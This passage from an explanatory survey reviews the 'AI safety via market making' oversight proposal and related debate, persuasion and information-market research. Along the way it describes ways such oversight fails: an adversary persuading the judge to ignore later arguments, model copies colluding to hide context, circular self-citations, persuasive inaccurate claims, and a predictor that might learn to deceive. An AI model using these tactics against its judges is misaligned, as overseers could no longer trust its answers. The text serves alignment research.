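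The results offer modest support for cross-examination. Each of the 192 people faced one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. Of those 72, 40 (about a fifth of all 192) had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. For another 20, the model had given the right answer this time. An adversary that can query a copy of itself should be a better interrogator than a layperson with seven minutes per question. But the model under questioning would be more capable too, and the researchers warn that looking for contradictions may fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs are consistent.

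Half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before they began. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate when the model was wrong. That result is mildly encouraging for a scheme whose adversary argues for whichever side the current quote underweights, though the comparison was exploratory. The same group's final probabilities were less well calibrated than the others', which is a drawback for market making because the predictor trains on the judge's probability, not just on which side she picks.

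The other experiment gave people far more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to check, also written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, about the same as ten people who worked without AI. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

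For market making, this means the judge's final judgment may depend on which argument she hears first, and more evidence may not correct an early mistake. A predictor trained on such judgments would learn to predict the bias. The experiments don't show how strong the effect would be in Hubinger's loop, where the judge isn't told which answer the model favours and an adversary is rewarded for attacking the conclusion she is about to reach. The experiments also used models from 2023 that had not been trained to persuade people.

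More recent models are persuasive even without such training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something non-political, elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes.

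The researchers trace most of this advantage to how much information the AI supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People were also poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

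An adversary trained to move a judge would probably find the same tactic. If accurate and inaccurate claims persuade about equally well, it has no incentive to prefer accurate ones until a later argument exposes the inaccurate ones. Developers could limit the length of each argument, which removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters in this study. But this would also restrict how much true information reaches the judge, and market making already needs long transcripts for hard questions.

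However, nobody argued against the AI in these conversations, so the study can't show whether a rebuttal from an equally capable opponent would defeat false claims, as Hubinger's scheme requires. The researchers also asked participants for their opinions on political questions and didn't reward them for being right, so the participants weren't acting as judges.

In a September 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people for their views again five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This bears on when to record the final judgment. Hubinger's judge gives her verdict as soon as she has read the arguments, so the predictor learns to forecast her opinion when it is most likely to change. If most of the change fades within months, that opinion isn't her reflective equilibrium, even if the quote was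 stable, but waiting months for each verdict would make training too slow to be practical.

### Judges who stop reading

The quote can also settle because the judge stops listening. Another commenter under Hubinger's post imagined a first argument that pushes the judge as far as possible from the predictor's quote and persuades her to ignore everything after it. The adversary collects the largest reward available on that step. No later argument can change the judge's answer, so the quote stays where it is and the loop ends. Someone else suggested a cruder version, in which the text tells the judge to run out of the room.

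The stability test can't distinguish this outcome from one in which the judge has heard every argument and made up her mind. Cross-examination doesn't help, because she never reads the result. The commenter noted that debate seems to have the same weakness. Developers could require her to read the whole transcript, but that wouldn't make her take it seriously. An argument that convinces her that all later arguments are lies would have the same effect as sending her away, and it might sound like good advice in a process that uses adversarial models.

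### Questions that take too long

Some questions may need far more argument than any transcript can hold. A commenter asked Hubinger to imagine putting the question "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" to an educated person in 1690. People have argued about it ever since and still haven't settled it. The commenter asked how the predictor would handle a question that is as hard for people today as that one was in 1690.

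What a prediction shows depends partly on the stopping rule. If training always stops after a fixed number of passes, the predictor learns what the judge thinks at that point. On a slow question, this may reflect little more than her background and temperament. The problem would be smaller if she kept her probability near 50% until she had heard enough, but the commenter doubted that most people could.

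Hubinger prefers to continue until the quote converges, but some questions wouldn't converge in the time available. The commenter suggested discarding those questions from training and asked whether the predictor might still extrapolate to the judge's eventual view. But the training data would then contain only questions that people settle quickly. On those questions, a model that forecasts the judge's eventual view would give the same answers, and so have the same loss, as one that forecasts her view after some large, fixed number of passes. The two models would still give different answers to the reader of 1690.

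Hubinger said he couldn't predict which one training would produce, because it depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows. He guessed that current methods on a larger scale would produce a model that tries to trick its users. If the model wasn't deceptive, he expected it to pursue some odd substitute for the judge's view. If it really did report her view after some number of passes, he expected something like an average over possible stopping points, with exponentially less weight on later ones, rather than a fixed cutoff. For instance, if each pass had a 10% chance of being the last, everything after the fiftieth would carry about 0.5% of the weight. An argument that people needed centuries to find would have almost no effect on such an average.

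The commenter was worried about urgent decisions, such as whether to accept a proposed system of government by AI, or how to respond to a hostile superintelligence that demands most of humanity's resources. People might need a lot of time to settle such questions but have very little. Hubinger agreed that the problem deserved serious attention. He would prefer people to put off irreversible decisions until they understand more, but said this might not be possible.

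## Arguments that cite the predictor's own answers

Market making can require a longer argument than there is room for, even on a question of plain arithmetic. In the comments under Hubinger's post, Shah imagined a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. If the list has 1,024 numbers, someone has to take her through all 1,023 additions, because she has no reason to believe the adversary when it states the total of half the list.

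A debate needs only about ten steps. One debater states a total for each half of the list, and the opponent picks the half whose total it thinks is wrong. They split that half again and continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. If the first debater lied about the total for the whole list, the total for at least one half must also be wrong, so the opponent always has a wrong total to pick.

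Shah made the general point with an analogy from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. The analogy replaces the judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. One can then ask which class of problems each scheme could solve with such a judge. Two classes matter here:

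- NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Shah matched market making with the complexity class NP, because the adversary has to find a proof short enough for the judge to read in full. He matched debate with PSPACE, because the judge reads only one path through a tree of arguments that can be exponentially larger than the transcript. In market making, the judge has to reach the right conclusion herself, rather than tell which of two arguments is better, as she does in a debate. He concluded that market making would give worse answers than debate for transcripts of the same length, and would cost more to train if its transcripts were much longer.

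### Summing four numbers

Hubinger replied that the adversary can do much better if it can quote the predictor's answers to other questions as evidence, which the amended version of *AI safety via market making* allows.

Suppose the list is 7, 4, 9, 6. Both models can see all four numbers. The judge listens to only two forms of argument and ignores everything else:

- "The sum of this one number is the number itself."
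- "The sum of this list is z, because the predictor says that the first half sums to x and the second half to y, and x + y = z."

She can check the addition in the second form herself, but she takes x and y on trust. Call the predictor unexploitable if no argument that she would accept could change its answer. Hubinger's proof works upward from the shortest lists:

1. Asked for the sum of the single number 7, an unexploitable predictor must say 7. If it said anything else, the adversary could earn a reward with the first form of argument. The same goes for 4, 9 and 6.
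2. Asked for the sum of 7 and 4, it must say 11. The only argument available quotes its answers for the two halves, which are 7 and 4 by the previous step. In the same way, it must say 15 for 9 and 6.
3. Asked for the sum of all four, it must say 26, because the adversary can quote 11 and 15, and the judge can add them.

The same reasoning covers a list of any length. The predictor gives the right total in its first quote, and no transcript needs more than one argument. The adversary earns nothing once the predictor is right, but the proof still depends on it, because the arguments it could make rule out every other answer. The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce an unexploitable predictor, which Shah's coin example put in doubt.

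### From sums to every computable problem

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) extends this argument from addition to computation in general. A computer program runs in small steps, and the judge can check any one of them. To decide whether a program will output "yes" or "no", she accepts an argument of the form "one step takes the program from this state to that one, and the predictor predicts that it will output 'yes' from there". If the program is one step from finishing, she can check the answer herself, so an unexploitable predictor must get that case right. It must then also be right two steps from the end, then three, and so on back to the start.

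One obstacle is that the program's memory may hold far more than the judge could ever read. Hubinger addresses this with pointers, short labels that stand for texts of any length, which may themselves contain labels. The judge follows a pointer only to the small piece of memory that the current step uses. He proves that market making with pointers reaches R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some program always answers correctly in finite time.

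Without pointers, the judge can ask about one step of the computation at a time, such as what the program was reading at step 5,000. She has to be able to read the step number, but even a run of 2^100 steps needs step numbers of only 31 digits. This version reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), gives an updated list of what he and others had proved:

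| Scheme | Class | What the class contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory |
| Market making with citations | EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Problems whose "yes" answers have proofs checkable in exponential time |
| Market making with citations and pointers | R | All problems that some program can settle |

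These are lower bounds, so a scheme may be stronger than its entry suggests. Schemes other than market making also reach the higher classes. The follow-up proves that amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult that same model, also reaches EXP, and amplification with pointers had already been shown to reach R.

The proofs need strong assumptions. They assume that the judge can solve any problem that is solvable in polynomial time and can consult the models instantly. They also assume that training can produce models of unlimited ability, and that the resulting predictor has the lowest possible loss on every question. Finally, the judge has to know the right strategy for the problem and always follow it. Under these assumptions the predictor's answer is correct, but the judge cannot confirm this and has to trust that the training worked.

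The assumption about the judge is unrealistic even for easy complexity classes. A commenter pointed out that multiplying a trillion numbers together is a polynomial-time problem, but no person could do it. A complexity class describes how the work grows as questions get longer, so it is a poor guide to what a person can do in a fixed number of hours.

### When answers support each other in a circle

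The number-summing proof works because each argument cites the predictor only on shorter lists, and the chain of citations ends at single numbers. Shah objected that nothing guarantees that citations will end this way in general. Suppose the predictor says that 8 − 5 is 2. The adversary can defend this by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 is 8, and then defend that answer by citing the first one. People can see that these answers are wrong, but Shah asked readers to imagine much longer equations, where the judge can check the rearrangement but not the equation itself.

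The circle would break if the predictor got a neighbouring question right. If it answered that 3 + 5 is 8, the adversary could cite this to show that 8 − 5 is 3. But a predictor could be wrong about all such questions in the same way. One that treats every 5 as a 6 answers that 3 + 5 is 9 and that 9 − 5 is 3, and each answer supports the other. One that treats every 5 as a 4 is equally consistent. If the judge accepts only arguments that turn additions into subtractions and back, these predictors are all unexploitable, and so is one that adds correctly. To single out the correct predictor, she needs a different form of argument that leads to something she can check. For example, the adversary could argue that x + 5 is one more than the predictor's answer for x + 4, and continue down to x + 0, which she can check.

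Probabilities can go in circles too. Suppose the judge can check neither of two claims, and for each she simply adopts the predictor's quote on the other. Quotes of 0.9 on both claims are stable, because her final judgments match them exactly. Quotes of 0.1 on both are equally stable, as is any other equal pair, so where the predictor ends up depends on where it started. (Markets that pay traders according to other traders' reports have a similar weakness.)

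Evidence of the judge's own would help. If it points to 0.7 for both claims and she gives it a tenth of the weight, 0.7 becomes the only stable quote. But the quotes move towards it slowly. If each round of training sets the quotes to her latest judgments, a predictor that starts at 0.1 needs 39 rounds to get within 0.01 of 0.7. In Hubinger's proofs, the judge gives no weight to her own opinion of the answers she cites, because the purpose of citing them is to reach questions on which she has no opinion of her own.

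Hubinger thought that a judge could, in theory, arrange the arguments for any computable claim so that they never form a circle. Shah didn't expect people to manage this in practice. He compared it to the claim that a person could in theory write down a perfect reward for everything she wants. Outside arithmetic and similar problems, it is often unclear what a simpler case would be. For example, asking whether a new law would reduce crime leads to questions about policing, poverty and earlier laws. None of these is obviously easier than the original question, and some may lead back to it.

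### Early mistakes as evidence

Even without circular arguments, the predictor gives many wrong answers early in training. Once the judge trusts its answers to questions she can't check, the adversary can look for mistakes among them and cite those. Her final judgment is then also wrong, and training pushes the predictor towards it. Shah thought this would make bad training signals far more common.

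Even rare mistakes add up over a long chain of citations. Another commenter asked whether correct answers would still get a lower loss if the predictor were right only some of the time. In the number-summing scheme, suppose each sum the predictor gives has a 1% chance of adding a new mistake, that it also inherits any mistakes from shorter lists, and that mistakes never cancel out. For four numbers, the judge relies on two such sums and gets the right total 98% of the time. For 128 numbers, her total depends on 126 such sums and is right only 28% of the time. In the other 72% of cases, the loss would penalise a predictor for giving the true total.

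A third commenter was more hopeful, arguing that the predictor should learn short lists first because they are easy, and that a judge who knows this should trust citations about shorter lists more. Suppose the adversary has misled her about a list by citing the predictor's wrong answer for a longer one. On the next pass, it can point out that the last number is 12 and that the predictor gives 143 for all the others, so the total is 155. She should prefer this argument because it is more direct and relies on an easier question. Correct answers would then spread gradually from short lists to long ones. The commenter admitted that the idea is much less natural for subjects where it is unclear what counts as a simpler case.

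Hubinger suggested checking some of the citations. When an argument cites the predictor's answer to another question, training would sometimes run the whole loop on that question too, perhaps choosing the questions where a check would be most useful. This needn't add much computation. If each argument cites two answers and training checks each with 10% probability, including those cited during the checks, the total number of runs rises by at most a quarter on average. The checks would correct isolated mistakes, so fewer errors would build up in long chains of citations. They might not expose circular citations, because a run on "What is 2 + 5?" may only cite the predictor's answer to 8 − 5 again.

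Both men thought that circular arguments might not matter. Most true claims have many arguments in their favour, and Shah thought it possible that these would almost never all fail in a way that supports the same wrong answer, in which case the predictor would eventually have to settle on the truth.

Citations also shorten refutations, which Shah had feared might not fit in the transcript. Hubinger answered that the adversary can ask the predictor whether the judge should believe a false argument, then quote the answer in one line. Shah agreed that the scheme could solve any computable problem if the judge trusts the predictor and training doesn't break down, but he had already given reasons to doubt both conditions.

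He thought debate was somewhat less vulnerable to circular arguments than market making. Debaters make a single chain of claims in front of the judge, so an opponent can point out when the chain returns to an earlier claim, provided the whole circle fits in the transcript. In market making, the judge sees the predictor's answer without the reasons behind it, and the circle may include questions she never sees.

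### What the complexity results are worth in practice

Irving, the first author of the debate paper, agreed that schemes with opaque pointers go further in theory, and that market making reaches R on Hubinger's assumptions. He had no formal argument, but he doubted that this would remain the right result once a proof accounted for practical obstacles, such as the limited data that people can supply. The induction needs the predictor to be right about every intermediate question, and for a computation of 2^100 steps, people could judge only a tiny fraction of them. Irving still found market making interesting, and suggested that a version of the theory with limited human data might give a smaller class and be more useful.

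Pointers are another obstacle, because no real computer can store texts of unlimited length, or even the labels needed to point into them. Irving explains that in a related scheme, where two models compete to convince a judge, the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial limit while the models have to do an unbounded amount of work.

The same difficulty affects the rest of the table. A commenter argued that if no physical machine can in practice solve problems that need more than polynomial time, then nobody can build the optimal models that the proofs describe, and safety arguments that consider only optimal models wouldn't apply to the models developers train. Hubinger accepted most of this. He didn't think it counted against any particular scheme, but he agreed that developers would need guarantees that hold when training stops short of the optimum. Shah thought the proofs were still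 a worthwhile check. Similarly, he would have more faith in a learning algorithm derived from one with a proof of convergence, even if the proof's assumptions fail in practice.

Later work on debate has a similar gap. In prover-estimator debate, one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and another assigns them probabilities. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, suspects this is unavoidable and has asked researchers either to prove it or to find natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time algorithm would be enough.

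## Paying each argument by its effect on the final judgment

*AI safety via market making* rewards the adversary for moving the market's prediction, so the adversary can earn a reward for a misleading argument before anyone has answered it. The alternative is to wait until all the arguments are in, then reward each one according to how much the judge thinks it improved her decision.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh motivate this with the seller from the opening section, who can reveal a persuasive fact with or without its context. Suppose the logarithmic rule scores the buyer's forecast, and she pays for information by how much she thinks it has improved her expected score, judged as soon as she has read it. The persuasive fact alone, which moves her from 0.1 to 0.4, is then worth

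0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31,

and the two facts together, which leave her at 0.2, are worth

0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.04.

The seller earns seven times as much by leaving out the context.

A buyer who knew that the context existed could protect herself. In the paper's example, the context could also have been favourable and raised her estimate to 0.5. A seller with favourable context would show it to earn more, so the buyer could infer from silence that the context was unfavourable and set her estimate at 0.2. But this works only if she knows what the seller is leaving out, and on a difficult subject she often won't.

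### The marginal value mechanism

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh imagine a developer who can run as many copies of a model as needed, all with the same information. Each copy in turn reads the earlier messages and either adds one or stays silent. The exchange ends when a copy expects to earn nothing by speaking. After each message, the judge notes what she would decide if she had to stop there.

Let d₀ be her decision before any message and dₙ her decision after message n. Let U(d) be how well decision d would turn out, and cₙ the cost charged for message n (the paper calls it a price). When the exchange is over, message n earns

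Rₙ = E[U(dₙ) − U(dₙ₋₁) | all messages] − cₙ.

Nobody ever observes U, so the judge estimates it from everything she has read by the end. Without the cost, a copy could hand over everything it knows, which would be more than any judge could read.

If the decision is a forecast with a logarithmic score, and h is the final judgment, a free message that moves the judge from p to q earns

h ln(q/p) + (1 − h) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

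In the program example, where the final judgment was 0.3, treating the quotes as the judge's provisional answers gives these rewards:

| Argument | Change in quote | Hubinger's reward | Reward at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program passed 10,000 tests | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.50 |
| No test used outside input | 0.8 to 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.58 |
| Nothing new | none | 0 | 0 |

A speaker who presents the test results alone now receives a negative reward. The two rewards add up to 0.08, which is the judge's total gain from moving from 0.5 to 0.3. A speaker who presents both facts in one message receives that 0.08.

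This is Hanson's market scoring rule with b = 1, settled by the final judgment. The intermediate quotes cancel out, so the liar in Christiano's objection no longer gains by splitting his information. His payments add up to ln 2, or 0.69, whether he hands over the file at once or in 2,500 pieces.

However, the delay removes the myopia that Hubinger wanted. A message's reward now depends on the replies to it, so training teaches the model to anticipate them. An overseer would have to distinguish this foresight from the kind that worries Hubinger.

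### The same payment when the outcome is known

This form of payment predates its use in AI oversight. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2012; first presented in 2009) describes a way to pay people for information about an event that everyone will eventually observe. Each person receives the score of the group's probability based on her report and all earlier ones, minus the score of the probability based on the earlier reports alone.

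Suppose someone later learned whether the program was secure. If it was, the test results would earn 0.47 and the missing context would lose 0.98. If it had a flaw, the test results would lose 0.92 and the context would earn 1.25. Weighting these figures by the judge's final probabilities, 0.3 for secure and 0.7 for flawed, gives averages of −0.50 and +0.58, as in the table. So if those probabilities are calibrated, the marginal value mechanism pays the same as Conitzer's would on average. If they are systematically wrong, it rewards the arguments that misled her.

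Conitzer proves that each person does best to report truthfully if everyone else does, for the same reason as in Hanson's market. The proof assumes that the person reporting can't influence the event. It doesn't apply when a judge settles the payments, because every message can then also change the settlement.

This payment scheme also relies on people not knowing each other's information. Conitzer points out that someone who knew another person's information would generally want to report it too, to collect the payment for it. Copies of one model all know the same things, so the first copy to speak has a reason to say whatever the others might be paid for.

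Payments that depend on speaking order can also look unfair. In one of Conitzer's examples, two people each see one random bit, and the claim is that the bits match. The first report leaves the probability at 0.5 and earns nothing, while the second moves it to 0 or 1 and earns the full 0.69. Someone who contributes a lemma has the same problem if somebody else supplies the proof that uses it. Conitzer solves this by averaging each person's payment over all possible orders (the Shapley value), which gives each person 0.35 here. A judge who has read all the arguments can't say what she would have thought after reading each subset of them, but a trained predictor might be able to estimate it.

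Conitzer thinks a literal version of his scheme is probably impractical, since it would require listing every possible report in advance and agreeing on prior probabilities. He therefore sketches a market with two kinds of participant. Some supply information in ordinary language, such as a friend of a candidate's staff who says that the team is highly motivated. Others, such as a retired campaign worker, know how much a report like that should change the odds, and they move the market price after each one. These two roles closely resemble Hubinger's adversary and predictor, but both groups get paid only after the election result is known.

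### The equilibrium theorem

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh ask which messages copies of a model would send if each tried to maximise its own reward under the marginal value mechanism. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every speaker, whatever has been said so far, chooses its best message given how later speakers would respond.

A message is inextensible if every worthwhile reply to it leaves room for a further reply that restores a position nobody can profitably challenge. The paper's theorem states that in equilibrium the first speaker gives an inextensible message and every later speaker stays silent. The first speaker chooses the inextensible message that the judge values most after reading it. In the program example, the first speaker would present the test results and the missing context together, because the test results alone would invite a reply.

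The published proof doesn't establish this. According to the proof, if the first message had a profitable reply, the next speaker could gain by deviating from the equilibrium, which is a contradiction. But making a profitable reply isn't a deviation, since an equilibrium would already include it. The proof needs to show that the first speaker loses something by leaving that reply to somebody else. The definition also mistakenly counts a reply as worthwhile if it is worth at least zero. Silence is worth exactly zero, so every message has a worthwhile reply and the chain of replies never ends.

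Both problems look fixable. The definition should count only replies worth more than zero. The missing step then follows from how the rewards add up. If the first message would draw replies, the first speaker can include them in its own message and collect all the rewards. None of the later rewards is negative, because each speaker could have stayed silent. So the first speaker never loses by saying everything at once, and it gains whenever someone else would have earned a positive reward.

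This repair works only if the speakers eventually run out of things to say and a combined message costs no more than its parts. Later speakers' responses must depend only on the information already given, not on who gave it or in how many messages. The judge must also react to a combined message as she would to the same points made one at a time. The paper's ideal judge, who updates by the laws of probability and shares the model's prior beliefs, does this, but people's first impressions can affect how they read what follows.

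Even with the repair, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge reaches the truth. A misleading message goes unanswered if a reply would cost more than it earns. Suppose convincing the judge of the missing context requires an audit that costs 0.6. The reply would earn only 0.58 before costs, so nobody makes it. The first speaker presents only the test results, earns 0.19, and leaves the judge at 0.8.

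### When the truth is expensive to defend

The paper gives an example of the opposite failure, in which a true argument goes unsaid. A judge must choose between two options, A and B, and A initially looks better by one unit of value. A claim would make B look better by one unit, an objection to the claim would put A ahead again, and a rebuttal of the objection would put B back ahead. Given all the model's information, B is the better choice. The claim and the objection cost almost nothing, but the rebuttal costs 100.

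If a copy makes the claim, another copy can earn about 1 by making the objection. A third could answer with the rebuttal, but it would pay 100 to earn 1, so it stays silent. The judge goes back to A, and the copy that made the claim loses 1. The copies can predict this, so none of them makes the claim, and the judge chooses the worse option, even though the claim alone would have led her to the right choice for almost nothing.

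Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on such losses. The equilibrium message would be worse than the best possible message by at most some measure of the cost of defending the correct information, with both messages valued using everything the model knows. They haven't proved this for any measure. If the measure were the cost of the rebuttal, the limit in this example would be 100, while the judge's actual loss is 1. Such a limit is informative only when defending the correct information costs less than the decision is worth.

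Debate has a similar problem, known as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent can't find the flaw, even when both know there is one. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a protocol from 2024 works for debaters with limited computing power, but solves a narrower class of problems. It requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge.

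Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, prove a limit on how much computation an honest debater needs. In their protocol, described in the previous section, the model that assigns probabilities to the smaller claims can win on average against a false argument with computation comparable to its opponent's. However, some correct arguments also lose. A correct argument is sure to win only if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. This condition is hard to state correctly, and an earlier preprint defined it in terms of the wrong probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects the resulting error in the main theorem.

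The result doesn't apply to the marginal value mechanism, but it suggests a better kind of limit, one that compares the honest side's effort with the dishonest side's. A limit based only on the effort of defence can grow without bound even when the attack takes little effort.

### Collusion between speakers

Debate is a zero-sum game, so two debaters cannot increase their combined payoff by cooperating. The marginal value mechanism pays out the judge's total gain, which varies, and she believes she has gained more when her final judgment is further from her initial one. In the program example, the speakers earn 0.08 in total if she hears both facts, but 0.19 if they all keep quiet about what the tests left out.

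With only two speakers, one could present the test results and the other could stay silent in return for a share. This deal is fragile because the silent speaker could earn 0.58 by breaking it. But the speakers are copies of the same model, and training might make them care about their joint reward, in which case they would keep the deal.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh respond by leaving the number of speakers open, so that a newcomer can always break up a profitable agreement. This should work if each copy cares only about its own reward. It is less likely to work if the copies are disposed to cooperate, because the newcomer is another copy with the same disposition.

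A fixed limit on how much the judge sees can reward speakers for showing her an unrepresentative sample. In Shah's coin example, suppose the judge's score is minus the square of her error, and she can see at most ten of the 100 coins. Ten heads move her answer from 50 to 55, and ten tails move it to 45. Either way, by her own estimate, her score improves by 25, whether 60 of the coins are heads or only 20. If 60 are heads, a representative sample would move her answer to 51 and earn the speakers only 1.

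The mechanism does better without a limit and with free messages that can show any number of coins. If the judge's answer is wrong, a speaker can show her all the remaining coins, which moves her to the true count and earns the speaker the square of the distance she moved. Nobody can undo this because there are no coins left to show, so only the right answer can last. Hubinger's movement reward, by contrast, could give the adversary a reason to hide some of the coins.

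### Markets where software inspects the goods

Outside training, the people who hold useful facts are often independent sellers who want to be paid for them. A buyer can't tell what a fact is worth until she has seen it, and by then she has no need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, which others later named the buyer's inspection paradox.

A language model can avoid this problem because software can erase what it has read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) describes a simulated market, the Information Bazaar, that relies on this. A model acting for the buyer posts a question, and models acting for sellers offer passages from 725 research papers, each at a fixed price. The buyer's model reads the offers, chooses what to buy, and deletes the rest from its memory.

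One experiment used 30 questions to compare models that could read passages before buying them with models that saw only the titles of papers and sections. The models that could read first bought only the passage containing the answer more often. The increase was about 18% for Llama 2, 17% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-3.5. For the same spending, Llama 2 also tended to give better answers when it could read first, as judged by GPT-4. Without inspection, spending more than about 50 credits brought no further improvement. These models all date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment also couldn't test for the fact-checking failure, because the sellers were simple retrieval systems with no reason to withhold context.

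Inspection alone doesn't prevent that failure, because a model that reads the persuasive fact before buying it still hasn't seen the context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore propose a recursive inspection protocol, which treats whether to buy a fact as another decision that sellers can offer information about. While one model considers the persuasive fact, another seller can offer it the context. A second model then decides whether to buy that context, and the process can repeat down to a fixed depth.

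Any information the models buy along the way has to stay available for the original decision. In the paper's example, a buyer can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. A third offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins, but only as help in deciding which of the other facts to buy. If the buyer's models discard this fact after the purchase, she avoids legumes and eats the rice. If they keep it, she boils the legumes, which is the best choice.

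The authors prove that an ideal buyer who hasn't yet seen any offers expects to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other of the same depth, provided that no decision uses information offered for it unless that information is paid for. She may still have regrets afterwards, because once she knows the best choice, she would rather have made it without buying the information that led her to it.

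The protocol assumes that sellers already have the information and can retrieve it easily. The authors consider it unsuitable for training, where a model has to do substantial work to produce each answer, so they designed the marginal value mechanism. An earlier forum post, *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, was more optimistic and proposed training a model directly on the profits it makes by selling information to human raters and the models working for them.

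The post leaves one information leak unresolved. Someone is more likely to buy evidence that Bigfoot exists than evidence that it doesn't, so the purchase reveals something about the content of the evidence. According to the post, this should matter less in training, where developers control who sees what. Pallavi Sudhir lists reinforcement learning from recursive information markets as current work. The 2026 paper includes a working server for the inspection protocol but no experiments with either mechanism.

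## Tests of the predictor and adversary scheme with language models

Much of the dispute over market making is about what training would do. Hubinger hoped that training would make the predictor better than the original language model at forecasting what a person will think after seeing the relevant arguments, and *AI safety via market making* called for experiments to check this. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the predictor and adversary this way. Two projects have run the loop with models that were not given this training.

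*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) describes a small implementation that Holmes wrote for an online course on AI alignment, where it won a prize. The implementation showed that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can play the predictor and the adversary. Holmes had not implemented the step that updates the models, and said the work fell short of evaluating the proposal.

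### A model argues with its own copy

Gho and colleagues ran the loop on 16 models and five sets of questions with known answers. (They mistakenly credit Hubinger's proposal to Holmes.) One copy of a model, called the market maker, reads a question and writes a claim, its reasons and a probability. A second copy, called the trader, reads this and writes one sentence intended to move the probability as far as possible. The market maker then judges the question again, taking the trader's arguments into account. The loop stops after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another. The researchers compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and last judgments.

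The market maker gives its own opinion, whereas Hubinger's predictor forecasts a judge's. No loss is applied to the market maker's quotes, and the trader receives no reward for moving them. The experiment therefore measures whether a model answers better after a copy of itself has argued with it.

The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas from online forums (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and moral intuition and fairness (two parts of the ETHICS benchmark). The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each model family, and the number of combinations of model and question set in which accuracy fell.

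| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice | Falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT (5 models) | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −1.00 | 11 of 25 |
| Qwen (7 models) | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 | 2 of 35 |
| Llama (4 models) | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 | 9 of 20 |

The −1.00 looks like a mistake. The five GPT models' results on that set average −0.31, and −1.00 is the average without GPT-4.1 nano, the only one of the five that improved.

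A few models account for much of the gain outside the Qwen family. GPT-4.1 nano improved on every set, by 5.9 points on average, while the other four GPT models averaged only 0.1. Llama 70B gained 17.0 points on TruthfulQA, and the other three Llama models averaged 1.0. Individual results range from a 20.1-point gain for Qwen 14B on justice to a 3.5-point loss for Llama 8B on moral commonsense.

Gho and colleagues conclude that market making consistently improves accuracy, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations, including 20 of the 45 outside the Qwen family. They give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell which changes are real. On a set of 800 questions, roughly the size of TruthfulQA, if one answer in ten changes between the first judgment and the last, the net change has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so changes of up to roughly two points could easily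 be chance. Accuracy rose by more than two points in 40 combinations and fell by more than two in only four. But 28 of those 40 gains came from Qwen models, so the evidence of improvement is fairly strong for Qwen and weak for the other models.

### Why better models may lose accuracy

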